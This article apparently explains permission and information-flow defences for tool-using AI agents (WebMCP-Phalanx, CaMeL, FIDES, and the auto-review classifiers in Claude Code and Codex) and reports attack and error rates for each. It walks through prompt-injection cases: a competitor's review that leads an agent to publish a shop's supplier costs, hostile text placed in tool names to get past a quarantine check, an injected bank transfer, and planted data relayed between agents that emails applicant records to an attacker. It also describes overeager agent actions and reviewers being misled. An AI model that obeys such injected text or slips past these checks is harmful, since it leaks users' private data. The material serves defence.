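| Tool | What it does | Capability | What could go wrong if the agent had only this tool |
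|---|---|---|---|
| `read_reviews` | Returns customer reviews from the shop's website | Untrusted content | A hostile review misleads the agent, which has no secrets and no way to send them |
| `read_costs` | Returns the prices the shop pays its suppliers | Private data | The owner sees figures they already have |
| `post_reply` | Publishes a reply under a review | Sends information out | The agent publishes a clumsy reply, which the owner can delete |

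The owner asks the agent to answer this week's reviews. One of them, written by a competitor, contains an instruction to include the shop's costs in the reply. If the model follows it, the agent looks up the costs and publishes them on the shop's website, where the competitor reads them. The theft requires all three tools.

A permission policy based on origin treats the three tools alike because they have the same supplier. A policy based on mutation does a little better because `post_reply` changes something, so the host might show the owner each reply before publishing it. But the tool only adds text, so its developer could honestly annotate it as non-destructive, and an owner with dozens of reviews to answer will soon want to approve it in advance.

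A host could instead base its decision on what has already happened in the session. For example, after the agent reads a review, the host could require approval for every reply. Another example, from Model Context Protocol, is a rule that blocks tools with outside access once the agent has accessed private data in the session. To enforce such a rule, the host needs to know which tools return private data, and the four existing annotations don't identify those tools.

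Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether. Companies usually fix these flaws in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from several suppliers. He also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. The owner could follow his advice with little inconvenience by keeping `read_costs` in a separate session, since answering reviews doesn't require it.

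### An earlier system that judged code by origin

Microsoft once built a permission system around where code came from. Code Access Security, part of the .NET Framework for Windows programs, collected "evidence" about each piece of code as it loaded, such as the website or network zone it came from. An administrator's policy then assigned permissions based on that evidence. Version 4 of the framework, released in 2010, dropped the machine-wide policy but kept the permissions, according to Microsoft's *Security Changes in the .NET Framework 4*. Microsoft's reasons included that the system was complex and hard to use. Another problem, Microsoft told developers, was that an application depended on every version of the .NET runtime having the same policy. After the change, the program hosting the code chose its permissions and could run it in a sandbox. The host could still use evidence to obtain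 a standard set of sandbox permissions. In *Code Access Security Policy Compatibility and Migration*, Microsoft now warns against using the system to enforce security boundaries based on code's origin, and newer versions of .NET don't support it at all. Microsoft dropped the policy for largely practical reasons, which are weak evidence about how well origin predicts risk but do show that rules based on origin can become too complicated for the people who manage them.

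### WebMCP-Phalanx: grading tools by origin and effect

A recent research design for WebMCP combines a tool's verified origin with a check on whether the tool changes anything. WebMCP is a draft web standard from the W3C that lets web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser, such as a `checkout` tool on a shop's page.

In a browser, "origin" roughly means the address of the site. The same-origin policy prevents one site's scripts from reading another site's data. But a page usually also runs scripts from advertisers and analytics companies, and these share the origin of the site that loaded them. The draft standard doesn't include a tool's origin in the list the agent receives, and any script on the page can replace or remove the site's own tools.

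*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two layers of protection. In the first, when a script registers a tool, the browser gives the script a credential that other scripts can't forge. A script must present the credential to replace or remove the tool. The browser also records the tool's origin, monitors what the tool does when it runs, and gives it one of three grades.

| Grade | Condition | Treatment |
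|---|---|---|
| Green | The origin is verified and the tool behaves as declared | The agent can use it directly |
| Yellow | The origin is verified, but the tool declares that it changes its environment | An AI briefly checks its text first |
| Red | The tool has no valid origin, or it has broken its declaration | The system quarantines or blocks it, and may ask the user |

If a tool claims to be read-only but contacts another server, its grade drops to red. The browser can therefore catch some false labels that an MCP host would have to trust. But it catches them only after the tool has acted, so it doesn't prevent the first leak.

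Only a red grade can lead to an approval prompt. A mutating tool from a verified origin gets an AI check instead, which is more lenient than most hosts' default for MCP tools. The researchers didn't test the prompt.

The second layer splits the agent into a privileged agent, which can call tools, and a quarantine agent, which can't. Before the privileged agent receives tool descriptions and results, the quarantine agent checks them for prompt injections.

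The credentials worked well against the attacks they were meant to stop. Attempts to replace or remove the site's tools succeeded in all 20 runs without the credentials and in none with them. The researchers then hid instructions in tool descriptions and in the content tools returned, making 80 attempts of each kind against each level of protection.

| Protection | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through returned content |
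|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Grades only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Grades, plus fixed rules that strip out text | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Grades, plus the quarantine agent | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The grades alone made almost no difference. The browser assigns a grade when a script registers a tool, before the tool returns any content, so the grade can't reflect hostile text that arrives later. With the quarantine agent, the system completed 56 of 80 tasks in the description tests, compared with 61 when nobody attacked it. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.48).

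Fixed rules were weaker against attacks in tool descriptions because they left the tool's name in place. No attacks succeeded when the name had nothing to do with the task, but 70% did when it sounded like an essential step, because the agent called the tool based on its name. The quarantine agent stopped every attack in this comparison.

In another experiment, a tool on one page returned an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to a second page. Removing the tool at that point reduced successful attacks only from 80% to 70%, because the instruction was still in the conversation. When the system also withdrew trust from the tool's earlier results, no attacks succeeded. The same problem can arise in any host, since disconnecting an MCP server doesn't erase what the model has already read from it.

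### An attacker inside the trusted origin

The attacker in these tests was a compromised third-party script, such as an advertiser's, running on the legitimate site. The script shared the site's origin, and the browser issued it a valid credential when it registered a tool. The origin check therefore could not reject any tool on the page. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this failure. The credential proves that whoever changes a tool also holds the right to it, but not who that is or whether the site trusts them.

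They propose two additions to the standard. The browser would reliably identify each script, and the site would declare which scripts it trusts. Neither has been tested yet. Even with both, an attacker could compromise a script that the site trusts, much as a properly signed release can contain a compromised component.

When the researchers gave an attacker the quarantine agent's instructions and feedback on which attempts worked, the attacker got past it with 15 of 16 hostile descriptions, typically after one rewrite. The attacker moved the hostile instruction into the tool's name, and the agent called the tool before the inspection had finished. The proposed remedy is to hold every call until the system has checked all the text the agent can read about the tool, including its name.

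### Following the data instead of the tool

Some systems track where each piece of data came from, even when trusted and untrusted data arrive through the same tool. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program that calls the necessary tools.
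2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the results without showing them to the privileged model.
3. If the program needs to extract or summarise something from untrusted text, a quarantined model does it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter records the sources of each value and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks those records and allows or refuses the call.

In the shop example, the privileged model would write a program that reads the reviews, drafts replies and posts them. The privileged model never reads the reviews itself, so a hostile review can't add a step that looks up the costs. The review could still affect the wording of a reply, because the quarantined model has to read it. If the program needed the costs for another purpose, a policy could prevent it from publishing anything derived from them.

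CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call, so a long task may fail near the end. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It can reject a plan that would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, and it returns the problem to the model to correct.

FIDES, from Microsoft, attaches two labels to data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define how labels combine. If readers A, B and C may see one document and B, C and D another, a summary of both is open only to the readers they share:

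{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A summary of two documents is untrusted if either document is. Policies then use these labels to restrict what tools can do. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the request and its inputs are trusted. Another allows a tool to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

FIDES lets the planning model see more than CaMeL does. It hides a tool result only if the result would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential. When a task depends on hidden text, such as creating a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting, a quarantined model can read the text and answer yes or no. This limits the email's influence on the plan to a single bit.

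Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks and a set of prompt injections. Without policies, an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 injected instructions, and FIDES carried out 21. With policies, neither carried out any. The policies therefore provided the protection, while the design of FIDES determined how much useful work the agent could still do.

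| Tasks completed without an attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy stops GPT-4o from completing many tasks, but GPT-4o is an old model. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that is now also old, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Better models can't recover all the lost tasks, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent.

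### Where the labels come from

Both systems still depend on origin, because someone has to decide which data to trust. In FIDES, code wrapped around each tool assigns the labels. For example, it might treat a company database as trusted and the public web as untrusted. CaMeL likewise treats the output of some tools as trusted.

Both also trust tool descriptions. An MCP server's supplier writes those descriptions, so a malicious server could use them to give instructions directly to the privileged model. The user or an administrator still has to decide which servers to admit, and origin may be the only evidence available. Lee and colleagues similarly object that CaMeL assumes the system has already identified what to distrust.

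The FIDES test also used information that a real host lacks. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but someone who connects a new server doesn't know which fields an attacker will use. The safe choice is to distrust everything the server returns, which would probably block more tasks than the benchmark results suggest.

Labels can at least be more precise than a rule that covers a whole server. An email tool returns the sender's address, which mail servers can verify, and a message that could contain anything. A host can trust the address but not the message, even though both come from the same tool.

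Labels can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests three connected agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. Text that an attacker had planted in the database did not affect the database agent or the coordinating agent. But the coordinating agent included the text in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as the user's instruction and also emailed the data to the attacker.

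The proposed remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the remedy. Standard attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap, but the job applicant example shows that an attacker can exploit it deliberately. Agents completed fewer tasks with the remedy, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

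### Letting a second model judge each call

Most of the defences that Jha and colleagues surveyed for coding agents rely on a model's judgement. Several products now use a model to review tool calls in the user's place. That model can treat two calls to the same tool differently, regardless of who supplied the tool. These systems still use origin, mainly to decide whose words count as permission.

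In Claude Managed Agents, the `auto` policy also considers the agent's earlier calls and what the user has asked for. The service takes the user's intent only from user messages, not from tool results, web pages, MCP server responses or messages between parts of a session, so a hostile review can't count as the shop owner's permission. But if a developer's application forwards a stranger's text as a user message, the service treats it as the user's intent. Anthropic recommends requiring approval for any tool that such a stranger shouldn't be able to run unreviewed.

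Claude Code's auto mode gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the tool results, so hostile text in a result can't reach the classifier directly. Without the results, however, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a real query from one it invented. A separate check scans results from every source, including built-in tools, and warns the agent about suspected injections.

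Auto mode applies a similar idea to destinations. By default, the classifier trusts only the git repository the user is working in and treats other destinations as places where data could leak. Users can add their company's own services to the trusted list.

According to OpenAI, Codex's reviewer receives relevant tool outputs and can make its own read-only checks. This gives it more context than Claude Code's classifier but also exposes it to more hostile text. Its policy denies critical-risk actions outright and allows high-risk ones only with enough authorisation from the user. The supplier's annotations still help determine which MCP calls reach the reviewer.

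VS Code's Assisted permissions, available in Copilot sessions, use a model to assess each tool call and ask the user about any it doesn't approve. Microsoft warns that the model can make mistakes, but its guide gives no error rate and doesn't explain whether the model considers where a tool comes from.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for their coding agents.

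| Reviewer | Test | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, early version | 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Claude Code, early version | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, early version | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands | Missed 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Missed 7% |
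| Codex, April 2026 | Real requests to go beyond the sandbox | Refused 0.9% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | Missed 0.7% |

The two companies used different tests, so these figures don't show which reviewer is better. The 17% is also imprecise, since it represents about nine actions. The 0.7% comes from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) and covers only remote code execution, stolen secrets and uploads to outside services. Codex missed 9.8% when destructive deletions and altered data were included, though OpenAI considers most of those cases too minor to block.

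In most of the early misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Taking intent only from user messages stops anyone else from giving permission, but the classifier can still misinterpret what the user authorised.

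People approve dangerous commands far more often than auto mode does, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one approval prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

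Another comparison is harder to interpret. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections against both companies' agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no reviewer, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all of Claude's resistance. Codex gained more from its safeguards, since 19.03% of attacks on it succeeded without auto-review or the sandbox.

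OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead auto-review into approving commands, and the company doesn't present it as a security guarantee. Both companies limit repeated attempts. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in its last 50 reviews.

In the shop example, an AI reviewer would have a good chance of stopping the theft, because the owner never asked the agent to look up costs or publish them. But it might miss the theft, because the owner did ask the agent to post a reply. CaMeL would reliably keep the costs out of the reply if the program never fetched them. But if the owner asked the agent to do whatever each review required, such as issuing a refund or reordering stock, the privileged model couldn't choose the right steps without learning something from the reviews. An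 AI reviewer could judge those calls one by one, though it would get some of them wrong.
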